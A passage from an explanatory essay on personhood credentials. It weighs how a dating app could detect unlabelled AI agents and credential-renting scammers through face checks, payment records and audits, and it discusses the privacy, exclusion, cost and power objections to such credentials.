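3. **Check at random.** About once a month, while messages are going out from an unlabelled account, the app asks the holder for a face check. Someone who rented out their credential may be asleep or at work. If such people pass half of their checks, only about three of the 200 accounts will survive six checks.
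4. **Use payment records.** A payment firm alerts the app when several unrelated users send money to the same match. This can expose a human scammer too.
5. **Suspend the credential.** A holder whom the app catches can't simply return under a new name.

| Claim | New evidence | Who controls it | What remains self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a real person" | Credential | Issuer | Whether the holder has lent it out |
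| "I write my own messages" | Random face checks and activity logs | App | Whether a user who is present copies from a chatbot |
| No intent to defraud (implied) | Payment records | Payment firm | What the money was for |

A user who copies a chatbot's lines by hand will pass every check, so the app would do better to ban only unlabelled agents that run unattended, since it has some evidence of those. Adler and colleagues mention speculation that platforms tolerate fake accounts because these inflate their user numbers. An outside auditor should therefore choose which accounts to check and keep the results. Otherwise, the app's enforcement figures would be another self-report.

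### Privacy, exclusion, cost and power

The new evidence would reveal a lot about innocent users, including whom they date and when they are awake. Governments may also want it. Biometric Update's *World ID, Dock deconstruct decentralized identity model for age of bots* quotes a speaker who says the US Department of Homeland Security has sent platforms hundreds of subpoenas for the identities behind accounts, some of which were perhaps critical of the government. A platform that uses personhood credentials has an advantage over one that checks passports, because it has no legal name to hand over. But it may still have an email address, a network address and years of private messages.

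Some people would also find it hard to get a credential. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identification. They suggest allowing several kinds of issuer and using credentials for extra features rather than basic access. This would keep more people online, but they acknowledge that others may distrust anyone who remains unverified.

Record-keeping takes the most time for organisations that do many small tasks. A small charity that publishes one AI-assisted newsletter a month would barely notice the work, but a publisher with 200 AI-written articles a day would spend nearly seven hours on records if each took two minutes. However, a publisher that can't spare two minutes to record a review probably didn't have time for the review either.

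The objection about power seems the hardest to answer. A government that issues credentials could deny them to dissidents, and a large platform could refuse to recognise a rival's credentials. A private issuer can pay people to join. *'I sold my iris; now what?'* (Global Voices, 2025) reports World's figure that at least 400,000 residents of São Paulo gave it their iris scans in about four months, and some interviewees were mainly interested in the cryptocurrency. Sam Altman co-founded World and also runs OpenAI, so he could profit both from agents that pass as people and from the system for telling them apart.

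Adler and colleagues recommend audits and several competing issuers, so that no single issuer can shut a person out. But each additional issuer gives everyone another credential, including people who rent theirs out. If the dating app accepted five issuers, the scammer could run 200 profiles by renting credentials from only 40 people.
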